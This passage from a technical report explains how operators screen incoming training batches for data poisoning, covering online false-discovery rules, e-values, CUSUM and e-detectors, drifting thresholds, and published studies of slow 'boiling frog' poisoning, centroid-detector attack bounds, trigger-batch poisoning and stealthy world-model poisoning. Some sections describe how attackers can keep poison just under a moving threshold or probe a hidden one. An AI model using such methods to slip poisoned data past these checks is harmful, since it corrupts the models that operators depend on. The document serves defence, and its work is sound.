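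Suppose that the defender tolerates half of all flags being false, starts with $w_0=0.25$ and uses $\gamma_i=6/(\pi^2i^2)$. With no flags so far, the tenth batch is tested at a level of 0.15%. If the test flags it, the level rises to 15% for the eleventh batch, then falls to 3.9% for the twelfth and 0.19% for the twentieth. The higher levels help catch poisoned batches that arrive close together. But a false alarm raises the next levels just as much as a genuine one, so one unnecessary review can quickly lead to another.

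The rule is much less suitable when poisoning is rare. If every batch is clean, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising any flag. To limit that chance over an endless stream, the test levels have to shrink towards zero. In the example, after 99 batches without a flag, the next one is tested at about 0.0015%, and ranking would need more than 65,000 clean batches to reach that level.

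Lu and colleagues use the results of later review to recover some of the lost sensitivity. Once reviewers confirm that a flagged batch was poisoned, its level no longer counts towards the estimate of false flags and can be spread over later batches. Their method also works if feedback arrives late or only for flagged batches, as it would in offline review. But the gain is small when the levels are small, so confirming that the tenth batch was poisoned would recover only its 0.15%.

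Javanmard and Montanari's proof requires the $p$-values of clean batches to be independent of each other and of those of poisoned batches. According to *e-GAI* (2025), the guarantee for rules of this kind also holds under one form of positive dependence, but neither condition is common in practice. Bates and colleagues prove that ranking against a shared calibration set produces this form of dependence. But their result assumes a fixed scoring method, and the screening loop changes the trusted model whenever it accepts a batch.

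Some methods work under any dependence. Javanmard and Montanari give a version of LORD that does, at the price of smaller levels, and a newer rule called e-LOND replaces $p$-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average for clean batches is at most 1, so a clean batch reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. If there have been $R$ flags so far, e-LOND flags batch $t$ when its e-value reaches

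$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R+1)}.$$

With the same 50% tolerance and $\gamma_i$, the tenth batch needs an e-value of at least 329 to be flagged if no earlier batch has been flagged, and at least 82 if three have.

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, describe two improvements to e-LOND that never flag fewer batches and sometimes flag more. With one of them, a flag on the first batch in this example lowers the limit for the second from 6.6 to 1.6. The computation needed for that version's limits grows with the square of the number of batches, while the other version's grows only with the logarithm.

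A defender who can wait for all $m$ batches before flagging any can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the batches' $p$-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th value is at most $\alpha i/m$, and flags the batches with the $i$ lowest values. Bates and colleagues show that this controls the false discovery rate even with a shared calibration set. The defender must score all $m$ batches against the same trusted model and keep them out of the trusted set until the last one arrives.

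### Multiplying the evidence

The methods so far test each batch separately, so they miss poison that is too weak to detect in a single batch, however often it recurs. An e-process combines the evidence from successive batches. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a non-negative running quantity whose average on clean data is at most 1, however the observer decides when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ on clean data is at most $\alpha$.

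This resembles a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, at fair odds, that the data are poisoned. If the data are clean, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The defender can therefore check the total after every batch and flag the stream when it reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

Suppose $z$ is a batch's score in standard deviations above the clean average, and clean scores are independent and normally distributed. Then $e^{z-0.5}$ averages exactly 1 for clean batches, and the running product of these factors is an e-process, which measures the evidence of an attack. If an attack makes every batch score $z=1.2$, the product roughly doubles with each batch and passes 20 at the fifth. A test that flags single batches above 2.58, the two-sided 1% limit, would never flag any of them.

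A defender who has only ranks can use the factor $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, whose average for clean batches is also at most 1. The calibration set must grow with each batch, because $p$-values computed from a fixed set depend on one another, which makes multiplying their factors invalid. With 19 clean batches to start from, the largest possible factor for the first new batch is about 2.2. Four batches in a row that each outrank everything before them would raise the evidence to about 29.

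The evidence also shrinks during long clean periods. In the normal example, its logarithm falls by 0.5 per clean batch on average, so it is typically near −50 after 100 clean batches. If an attack with $z=1.2$ starts at that point, the evidence takes about 76 batches to reach 20.

### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by never letting the logarithm fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the control charts of the time ignored past observations, and that Page wanted an easily implemented method that made use of them. After each batch the defender computes

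$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is the amount of excess that the defender ignores. Clean batches usually score below $k$ and push the sum back towards zero, while a run of slightly high scores makes it grow.

With $k=0.5$, $h=4$ and six batches that each score 1.2, every batch adds 0.7:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
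| $S_t$ | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at the sixth batch. The evidence is spread over all six, so reviewers should examine every batch since the sum was last zero.

SAS, a maker of statistics software, publishes a table of average run lengths for CUSUM. For these settings, it gives an average of 335 clean batches between false alarms, which would be more than six years at one batch a week. Running a second CUSUM to catch scores that are too low reduces the average to 168 batches.

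A limit on single batches set at $z=2.75$ would have the same run length of 335. The next table compares how quickly the two methods react when poison raises the average score by a constant amount. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, and the single-batch figures are calculated from the normal distribution.

| Rise in the average score | Batches until alarm, single-batch limit | Batches until alarm, CUSUM |
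|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the averaging example, a rise of 1 corresponds to about 16 bad cases in a batch of 2,000. CUSUM detects this after about 8 batches, compared with 25 for the single-batch limit, but it is slower against large attacks. A defender can run both, though the average run length would then be closer to 170 batches than 335.

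Raising the limit $h$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. SAS gives these figures for $k=0.5$:

| Limit $h$ | Clean batches between false alarms | Batches until alarm after a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Each step multiplies the time between false alarms by almost three and adds only two batches of delay. This is a much better tradeoff than dividing the error budget, because the sum keeps growing for as long as the poisoning continues.

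The best $k$ depends on the attack. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the rise that the defender most wants to detect, so 0.5 is a common default when that rise is one standard deviation. An attacker who knows $k$ can try to keep the average score below it.

CUSUM also has formal support. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the reaction to a change as an optimisation problem and proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal. Lorden's delay measure is the average delay after a change that comes at the worst possible time and after the least favourable data. Shin and colleagues explain that CUSUM has the shortest such delay of all methods with the same average run length if the defender knows the distribution of scores both before and after the change, though a defender against poisoning seldom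 knows the distribution after it.

The published run lengths also depend on clean scores averaging exactly zero. The run length falls from 335 to 77 if they average 0.25, and to 27 if they average 0.5. Errors of this size are realistic, because when a defender compares every batch of 2,000 with the same 12,000 trusted cases, the chance error in the trusted average typically shifts all later scores by about 0.38, up or down. This affects a single-batch test less than it affects CUSUM, which adds the same error again with every batch.

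### Guarantees without a published table

The SAS table assumes independent, normally distributed scores. Shin and colleagues remove the need for normality with e-detectors, which start a new e-process at every batch and either take the largest or add them all up. If $L_t$ is the factor for batch $t$, such as $e^{z_t-0.5}$ or $1/(2\sqrt{p_t})$, the sum follows

$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0.$$

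Raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $b$ guarantees an average run length of at least $b$, provided that each factor averages at most 1 on clean data, given everything seen before it. On clean data, the average of $M$ at the alarm can't exceed the average number of batches tested by then. $M$ is at least $b$ at that point, so the average number of batches must be too.

The more general guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. To guarantee a run length of 335, the defender sets $b=335$. If every batch scores 1.2, the alarm then goes off at the eighth batch, whereas the CUSUM calibrated from the table took six. Using the largest e-process instead of the sum is equivalent to CUSUM on a different scale, and would take nine batches with this guarantee. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the defender can't calibrate the limit more precisely.

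A rule can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a rule that flags the first batch half the time and otherwise waits until the 700th has an average run length of about 350. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors rule this out, because their chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ batches is at most $t/b$. With $b=335$, that chance is at most 9% over 30 clean batches, compared with 79% for the repeated 5% test.

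E-detectors can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues do this by giving the e-process that starts at batch $s$ an initial weight $\pi_s$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. This weighting delays detection. Saha and Ramdas (2026) compare the two guarantees in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* and find that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the attack.

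For example, with weights $\pi_s=1/(s(s+1))$, a limit of 20 and an attack with $z=1.2$, the e-process that starts when the attack does needs 18 batches to reach the limit if the attack starts at batch 101, and 25 if it starts at batch 1,001. An unrestarted e-process needed 76 batches after 100 clean ones. Without the weights, five batches would be enough whenever the attack began, but the same limit of 20 would then guarantee only an average run length of at least 20.

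Most operators of a screening system have little reason to use the stricter guarantee. They expect the system to run indefinitely and can review an occasional clean batch, so choosing an average run length that matches the reviewers' capacity is more useful.

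## Can an attacker spread poison thinly enough to stay below the threshold?

An attacker can spread poison thinly enough to stay below the threshold if the defender tests each new batch only against the latest trusted set. Every accepted batch joins that set, so a slightly poisoned batch shifts the reference and makes the next poisoned batch look more normal. The long-duration attacks on Bayesian networks exploited this weakness, and the averaging example shows how large it is.

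### A reference that moves with the attack

Suppose again that there are 12,000 trusted cases, that batches contain 2,000, and that the defender uses a two-sided 1% limit. The attacker supplies whole batches, and so controls their averages exactly, and keeps each one just under the limit of

$$2.576\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{N(N+n)}}.$$

| Batch | Trusted cases before the test | Largest shift accepted | Total shift so far |
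|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | $0.0089\sigma$ | $0.0089\sigma$ |
| 2 | 14,000 | $0.0077\sigma$ | $0.0166\sigma$ |
| 3 | 16,000 | $0.0068\sigma$ | $0.0234\sigma$ |
| 4 | 18,000 | $0.0061\sigma$ | $0.0294\sigma$ |

If the bad cases are $3\sigma$ above the true average, this takes about 196 of them among 8,000. The same total shift in a single batch would be 8.5 standard deviations from normal, and any test would catch it.

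If the defender pools the four batches and tests them together against the original 12,000 cases, the 1% limit is only $0.0149\sigma$, about half the shift that got through. Chance shifts point in random directions and partly cancel, so the sum of four is typically only about twice as large as one, while the attacker's shifts all point the same way and add up in full.

An attacker who mixes bad cases into someone else's honest data has less control. Aiming exactly at the limit would raise an alarm on about half of the batches. Aiming at half the limit gets all four batches through about 66% of the time and moves the average by about $0.015\sigma$. The pooled test flags an attack of that size about half the time.

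### Testing against a frozen reference as well

The gap widens as the attack continues. After $t$ batches, an attacker who stays just under the moving limit has shifted the average by approximately

$$\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{tn}{N}\right),$$

which grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. A frozen reference, meaning a trusted set that the defender never enlarges with screened data, does impose a ceiling. The next table compares the largest total shift that each test lets through.

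| Batches | Each batch against the latest trusted set | Each batch against the frozen reference | All batches pooled against the frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.009\sigma$ | $0.009\sigma$ | $0.009\sigma$ |
| 4 | $0.029\sigma$ | $0.025\sigma$ | $0.015\sigma$ |
| 12 | $0.063\sigma$ | $0.041\sigma$ | $0.019\sigma$ |
| 52 | $0.131\sigma$ | $0.056\sigma$ | $0.022\sigma$ |

If each batch is tested separately against the frozen reference, the batches can never shift the average by more than $0.062\sigma$ without raising an alarm. Pooling the batches lowers this limit to $2.576\sigma/\sqrt{12{,}000}$, or about $0.024\sigma$. The remaining limit comes from chance error in the original 12,000 cases, so only a larger frozen reference would lower it further.

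A defender should therefore test against both the last accepted state and a frozen reference. The first comparison shows which batch caused a sudden change, and the second detects gradual change. Running the pooled test after every batch reintroduces the repeated testing problem, so its threshold has to be somewhat higher than the one used in the table. A frozen reference also goes out of date when honest data change.

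CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from batch to batch, greatly reduces how far an attacker can move the average undetected, even with a moving reference. With the settings used earlier ($k=0.5$, $h=4$), it would flag the attack above at the second batch. An attacker with exact control could keep every score at 0.5 and never trigger it, but 52 such batches would move the average by only $0.025\sigma$, compared with $0.131\sigma$ for the attack above.

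### The boiling frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) named this kind of attack "Boiling Frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. They studied a detector for internet backbone networks that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few main patterns in how traffic normally varies across the network's links. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic falls outside those patterns.

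An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic first sends useless traffic, or "chaff", along the same route, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The detector retrains every week on the past week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. Chaff that it missed stays in the training data, so the next week's detector tolerates a little more of it.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that an anomaly detector for Abilene, a research network with 12 sites, missed 4% of floods when there was no poisoning.

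| Poisoning beforehand | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, 4% extra traffic on the poisoned links | 8% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic | 24% |
| Three weeks, volume growing by 5% from week to week | 50% |

The evidence for slow poisoning is less realistic than the evidence for one-week attacks. In the 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested slow poisoning on simulated traffic without long-term trends, because six months of real Abilene data varied too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for the detector, so its failure there is a strong result. On a network with unsteady traffic, an operator would also struggle to tell slow poisoning from normal drift.

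Rubinstein and colleagues' defence replaces the variance in PCA with a measure based on medians, which outlying chaff affects much less. They also needed a new alarm threshold, because the usual formula assumes normally distributed errors and relies on averages. They fitted a distribution with heavier tails and estimated its centre and spread from medians.

Batch screening has a similar vulnerability if the defender recalculates the threshold from recently accepted batches. Poisoned batches that score just under the threshold add high scores to that data, so the threshold rises. A defender can avoid this by calibrating on clean batches that are as well protected as the frozen reference.

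### How far an attacker can push an online detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves limits on this kind of attack for a simple detector. The detector stores the average of its data as a centre and accepts a new point only if it is within a radius $r$ of that centre. Each accepted point then moves the centre. The attacker wants to move the centre far enough that the detector accepts a malicious point that was initially outside the radius.

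They assume that the attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add points. The best strategy is to place every new point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious point. Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved after $i$ attack points, measured in radii, and let $n$ be the number of initial points. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

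$$D_i\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The averaging example produced the same logarithm. If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of points and discards an old one for each new one, every attack point counts equally:

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}.$$

This result holds exactly if the detector removes an average point each time, and in expectation if it removes a random one. Kloft and Laskov consider it equally valid if the detector removes the oldest point. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two formulas give these minimum numbers of attack points.

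| Distance to move the centre | All data kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Discarding old data lets a detector adapt to legitimate changes in the data, but it also means that long attacks need much less poisoned data. In a test on real web requests, the attacker controlled all new data and the detector discarded the stored request nearest to each new one. The detector started with 250 requests, and the attacker needed to replace at most 35% of that number to get any of 20 kinds of exploit accepted.

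The outlook is much better when the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data. Honest points pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. An attack point pushes the centre forward by $r/n$, while an honest point pulls it back by $D\,r/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

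$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average. Moving it by a full radius takes half of all the data.

This bound assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. In reality, moving the centre leaves some honest points outside the accepted region, where they can no longer pull it back. If nothing stops this, the attacker can push out more and more honest data and then move the centre quickly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of honest points, the operator restores a safe earlier state and switches off learning for a while. The expected displacement then stays below

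$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For an attacker with 5% of the data, this is about 0.063 radii if $\alpha$ is 1% and 0.080 radii if it is 2.5%. A sudden rise in false alarms can therefore indicate poisoning, but to recognize the alarms as false, the operator usually has to review at least some of the rejected points and confirm that they were honest.

These results concern single points and a very simple model, so the exact numbers don't carry over to batch screening. They do suggest capping the share of accepted data that comes from any one source. The cap has to apply to the whole stream, and it works only if an attacker can't pose as multiple sources.

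### A clean batch can set off the damage

In all these attacks, the harm grows gradually. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can also arrive all at once. The attacker uses many updates to make a model sensitive to one future batch, while keeping accuracy close to normal. When that "trigger" batch arrives, a single update on it ruins the model's accuracy, even though the batch can be clean.

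In one test, an attacker poisoned an image classifier for 1,000 updates after 20,000 normal ones. Accuracy was still 82.09% after this preparation, but one more poisoned batch, the trigger, cut it to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. The test capped the size of each update, but the attacker could tamper with the updates more freely than someone who only supplies images. In simulated online learning, where the attacker could make only slight changes to the images, the final drop was about 3 to 11 percentage points.

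The screening loop has an advantage over a monitor of a model already in service because it tests the trigger batch before accepting it. A drop from 82% to 28% would raise an alarm under almost any score based on accuracy, but the alarm would point to a clean batch, as it did in three of the long-duration attacks on Bayesian networks. The attack relies on the order of the updates, so retraining from scratch on shuffled data would probably weaken it.

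### Limiting an attack by its timing

Most guarantees against poisoning assume a maximum number of bad cases, which is hard to enforce when an attacker can keep posting more. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), limit the attacker's time instead. Every case has a timestamp recording when it became available, and the attacker can't forge it. They use two measures:

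- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned case to the end of data collection.
- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned case to the last.

An attack that runs from January through March has a duration of three months. If data collection ends in August, the attack has an earliness of eight months. Within these limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of cases.

The temporal aggregation defence trains one new model per period on the data from the latest $n$ periods. The latest $k$ models then vote on each prediction. If the attack has an earliness of $\tau$ periods, only the last $\tau$ models can have been trained on poisoned data.

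Suppose 24 monthly models vote, each trained on one month of data, and the attack began within the last eight months, so at most eight votes are suspect. If the other 16 models split 13 to 3 between the top answer and the runner-up, the top answer still wins 13 to 11 even if all eight suspect votes go to the runner-up. A defender can check this for each prediction by counting votes.

An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods, and may have ended long ago, can poison at most $\tau+n-1$ of the models, where $n$ is the number of periods of data each model trains on. Training each model on more data therefore weakens the guarantee. With $n=6$, a single month of poison can affect six models.

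Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. Using 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could guarantee a sizable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the best single-model baseline classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

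The guarantee no longer holds once poison reaches more than half of the models, so a patient attacker can still succeed. Voting also doesn't raise an alarm or remove poison. It works well alongside screening because it forces the attacker to keep poisoning batches for months, which gives CUSUM or a pooled test more batches of evidence.

### Poison that looks normal to a frozen reference

A frozen reference model can't help if it scores the poisoned data as normal. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, June 2026) tested this on world models, which predict the result of each possible action so that a robot can plan. In its experiments, the operator periodically updates the world model with 5,000 recorded steps, and the attacker can alter up to a tenth of them.

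In one test, the defender uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) screen. At each step of a recording, the screen adds the distance between the recorded outcome and a clean reference model's prediction, then subtracts the median error in clean recordings. A recording's score is the highest value the sum reaches, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of clean recordings.

In the table, a higher stealth setting means the attacker must keep the poisoned data closer to the model's ordinary errors. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned recording scores higher than a random clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

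| Simulated task | Stealth setting | AUC | Poisoned recordings caught | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.99 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |
| Robot arm pushing | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
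| Robot arm pushing | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |

The screen detected some crude poisoning, especially in the pushing task, but almost none of the stealthier kind. The samples were small, with ten clean and ten poisoned recordings for walking and 50 of each for pushing. A 10% rate in walking therefore represents one recording, as does the difference between 8% and 6% in pushing.

Staying hidden limited the damage in some tests. At a setting of 0.9, the robot arm's average score fell by 8%, from 1,784 to 1,641. The humanoid's fell by 11% at 0.99. In a separate test at 0.9, however, the humanoid's score fell from 866 to 521, with large differences between attempts. Leaving out the steps that fitted the reference worst lowered the score in that test further, to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that this filter removed clean steps and kept poisoned ones.

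This screen measures how well the data fit a trusted model, so the result is little evidence about tests that compare models before and after training. In the pushing task, the reference model's average relative error was 0.081 on poisoned data and 0.080 on clean data. But after the world model trained on the poisoned data, its own prediction error in use was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model. Comparing the two models might therefore detect poisoning that the screen missed, but Hu and colleagues did not test such a comparison as an alarm.

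### Does it help to keep the test secret?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a common rule in security, a system should remain safe even if an attacker knows how it works. Kloft and Laskov follow this principle and point out that an attacker who can observe the traffic the detector receives can learn roughly the same model. Such an attacker can also estimate how clean batches score.

Hiding only the threshold gives limited protection. In the averaging example, an attacker who doesn't know whether the defender uses a 1% or a 5% limit can stay under the 5% limit to be safe, which is 1.96 standard deviations instead of 2.576. This reduces the total shift by about a quarter.

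A better option is to publish the method but keep a randomly chosen part of it secret, as cryptographers do with keys. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, start with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to rank higher than those in another. They compared a million values from a bell curve centred on zero with a million that were all either −15 or 15. Although the samples are very different, the test gave a $p$-value of 0.99 because neither tends to rank higher.

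The keyed version of the test applies a new secret random polynomial to both samples before each comparison. Squaring, for example, would turn both −15 and 15 into 225, making the difference between the samples obvious. The defender repeats the test with several polynomials and combines the $p$-values. In 1,000 simulations with samples of 50 values and nine polynomials, the combined $p$-values stayed close to zero for poisoned samples, while those for honest samples seemed largely unaffected.

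These simulations are a long way from a working defence. The attacker replaced the whole sample with two values, whereas a careful attacker would change a few cases in a hundred. The polynomials also had a degree of at most 4 and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Because adding a constant or reversing the sign doesn't affect a two-sided rank test, they give only 39 distinct tests, and an attacker could check poisoned data against all of them in advance. The nine $p$-values come from the same data and depend on one another, so the defender would need to calibrate the combined test on clean batches.

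A defender can also use other secrets, such as new quiz inputs for each comparison or a frozen reference that is kept private. Andreina and colleagues used private client data to check shared models, which helped against attackers who tailored their updates to the test.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can watch the model while it is still learning may be able to tell whether it accepted a poisoned sample. The attacker could then gradually locate a hidden threshold by submitting batches of varying strength and seeing which ones change the model's behaviour. Replacing the secret part before every test makes those observations less useful, and each batch that fails gives reviewers a sample of the attacker's data.

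## How should the threshold change when honest data changes?

A well-set threshold can become wrong without any attack. As the trusted set grows, each batch moves the model less, so the old threshold lets more poison through. When honest data change, clean batches score higher and set off more alarms. Recalibrating on accepted batches also raises the false-alarm rate, because screening has already removed the clean batches with the highest scores.

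### The trusted set grows

In the averaging example, a batch of 2,000 added to 12,000 trusted cases makes up 1/7 of the combined data, so the 1% limit of $0.0089\sigma$ catches a batch whose average is about $0.06\sigma$ too high. With 100,000 trusted cases, the batch makes up only 1/51 of the data, and the same limit catches it only if its average is $0.45\sigma$ too high. If each bad case lies $3\sigma$ above the true average, the batch must now contain about 300 of them, instead of 41, to have an even chance of raising an alarm.

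An operator can't see the problem in the alarm record. The old limit is now 20 standard deviations of the clean shift, so clean batches almost never reach it, and the operator might conclude from the lack of alarms that the data had become cleaner.

The formula gives a limit of $0.0011\sigma$ for the larger set, which a batch reaches when its average is $0.058\sigma$ too high. Once the trusted set is much larger than a batch, doubling it roughly halves the correct limit. A defender can avoid most of this adjustment by scoring the difference between the two averages directly, because the 1% limit on that difference falls only from $0.062\sigma$ to $0.058\sigma$ over the same growth. For a neural network, the defender can recalibrate at the new size or compare every batch with a random trusted sample of fixed size.

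### Honest data change

Suppose the defender compares each batch of 2,000 cases with a frozen reference of 12,000, and the average of the honest data rises by $0.01\sigma$ with each batch. The false-alarm rate climbs from 1% to 9% after three batches, 31% after five and 94% after ten. The test correctly detects a change but doesn't identify the cause.

Adding accepted batches to the trusted set helps, but slowly. After a single jump of $0.05\sigma$ in the honest data, the test holds back 31% of clean batches. Six accepted batches move the trusted average halfway to the new level, which lowers the false-alarm rate to about 7%. Meanwhile, the test holds back many of the batches that would update the trusted set.

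### Screening selects its own calibration data

A defender who sets the limit at the 95th percentile of clean scores holds 5% of clean batches. Suppose that the defender later resets the limit to the 95th percentile of the batches accepted since then. Those batches contain only the lowest 95% of clean scores, so the new limit lies at the 90.25th percentile of all clean scores ($0.95\times0.95=0.9025$), and the false-alarm rate is 9.75%. A second reset raises it to 14.3%. After $k$ resets, each based only on batches accepted under the latest limit, the rate is

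$$1-0.95^{\,k+1},$$

which passes one-half at the thirteenth reset even though the data have not changed.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, calls this kind of filtering "conditioning rather than purification". It leaves a distribution that is generally neither the clean one nor the original mixture. If a share $\varepsilon$ of incoming batches is poisoned, and the test accepts a share $p_c$ of clean batches and $p_d$ of poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the accepted batches is

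$$\frac{\varepsilon p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)p_c+\varepsilon p_d}.$$

If 5% of incoming batches are poisoned, a test that accepts 95% of clean batches and 10% of poisoned ones reduces the poisoned share to about 0.6% of accepted batches. If the test accepts poisoned batches as often as clean ones, the share stays at 5%.

Filtering also distorts the clean scores, by an amount that depends on the covariance between having a low score and passing the filter. The distortion disappears if the two are unrelated among clean data. Batch screening is an unfavourable case because it uses the same score to choose which batches pass and to set the next limit. Wang's numerical guarantees require an independent audit, and they don't cover an attacker who adapts the poison to the filter.

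In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the distortion on single images. They calibrated for a 1% false-alarm rate using data that contained some outliers. The table shows the actual false-alarm rates, averaged over six datasets.

| Treatment of the calibration data | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
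| Leave everything in | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Check the 50 highest scores and remove only real outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The unchecked method did badly even though it was given the exact number of outliers, because some of the highest scores belonged to normal images. Leaving everything in the calibration data kept false alarms low but made the threshold too lenient. With 5% outliers, the detector found only about half as many new outliers as it would have with clean calibration data. Checking 50 images recovered most of that loss. Checking 50 randomly chosen images instead produced a detector that found nothing, because 50 clean scores are too few for a 1% test.

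Bashari and colleagues assume that outliers usually score higher than normal data. An attacker could break this assumption by sending many unusually low-scoring batches, which would lower the alarm threshold and cause false alarms on honest data.

For batch screening, the results suggest returning the scores of held batches to the calibration data once reviewers clear them. If 100 clean batches arrive and the test holds five, returning those five scores restores the full clean distribution and keeps the 95th percentile where it was.

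### A stale threshold and a memory that poisons itself

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) examines what happens when nobody checks the data a detector learns from. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The study covers 96 settings with images, text and documents. Outliers made up between 1% and 50% of each stream, arriving at random in some streams and in bursts in others.

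A threshold calibrated once on training data, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, flagged 19.4% of ordinary test cases. Calibrating it on current ordinary cases instead gave a rate of 10.0%. Correcting for a change in the average did not reduce the excess false alarms, because the new data were more spread out than the training data. The same drift could increase false alarms proportionally more at a stricter threshold. If the scores were normally distributed and only their spread had changed, a 1% false-alarm rate would rise to about 6%.

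Adapting without checks caused a different failure in one type of detector, which keeps a memory of suspected outliers and is more likely to flag new cases that resemble them. The detector adds a fixed share of each batch to the memory, taking the cases that look most unusual. It does this even when a batch contains no outliers, so ordinary cases enter the memory and make the detector more likely to flag other ordinary cases.

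In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, more than 90% of the cases in this memory were ordinary by the end. The detector's AUC was 0.163 lower on average than without adaptation. A repeat with new random seeds gave a drop of 0.114.

### The feedback equation

Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong cases in the memory, and $q(\rho)$ the expected share of wrong cases among the next additions. Adding $k$ cases to reach a memory of $K$ changes the share, on average, to

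$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+\frac{k}{K}\big(q(\rho)-\rho\big).$$

The share rises while the new cases are worse than the existing memory and settles where $q(\rho)=\rho$. In Balachandran's measurements, $q$ was very close to a straight line, $q(\rho)=a+b\rho$. The intercept $a$ is the share of additions that would be wrong even with a perfect memory. The slope $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. When $b$ is below 1, the share settles at

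$$\rho^*=\frac{a}{1-b},$$

or at 100% if this exceeds 1. With $a=0.05$, a slope of 0 leaves 5% wrong cases, a slope of 0.5 leaves 10%, and a slope of 0.9 leaves 50%. At a slope of 1 or more, any positive $a$ eventually fills the memory with mistakes. Balachandran compares the slope to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

None of the 96 settings reached a slope of 1. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.929 to 0.959. The overall averages, $a=0.048$ and $b=0.947$, imply that about 91% of the memory would be wrong, but they combine streams that fail for very different reasons, as the separate fits show. The last column applies the formula to the published coefficients.

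| Outliers in the stream | Intercept $a$ | Slope $b$ | Implied share of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
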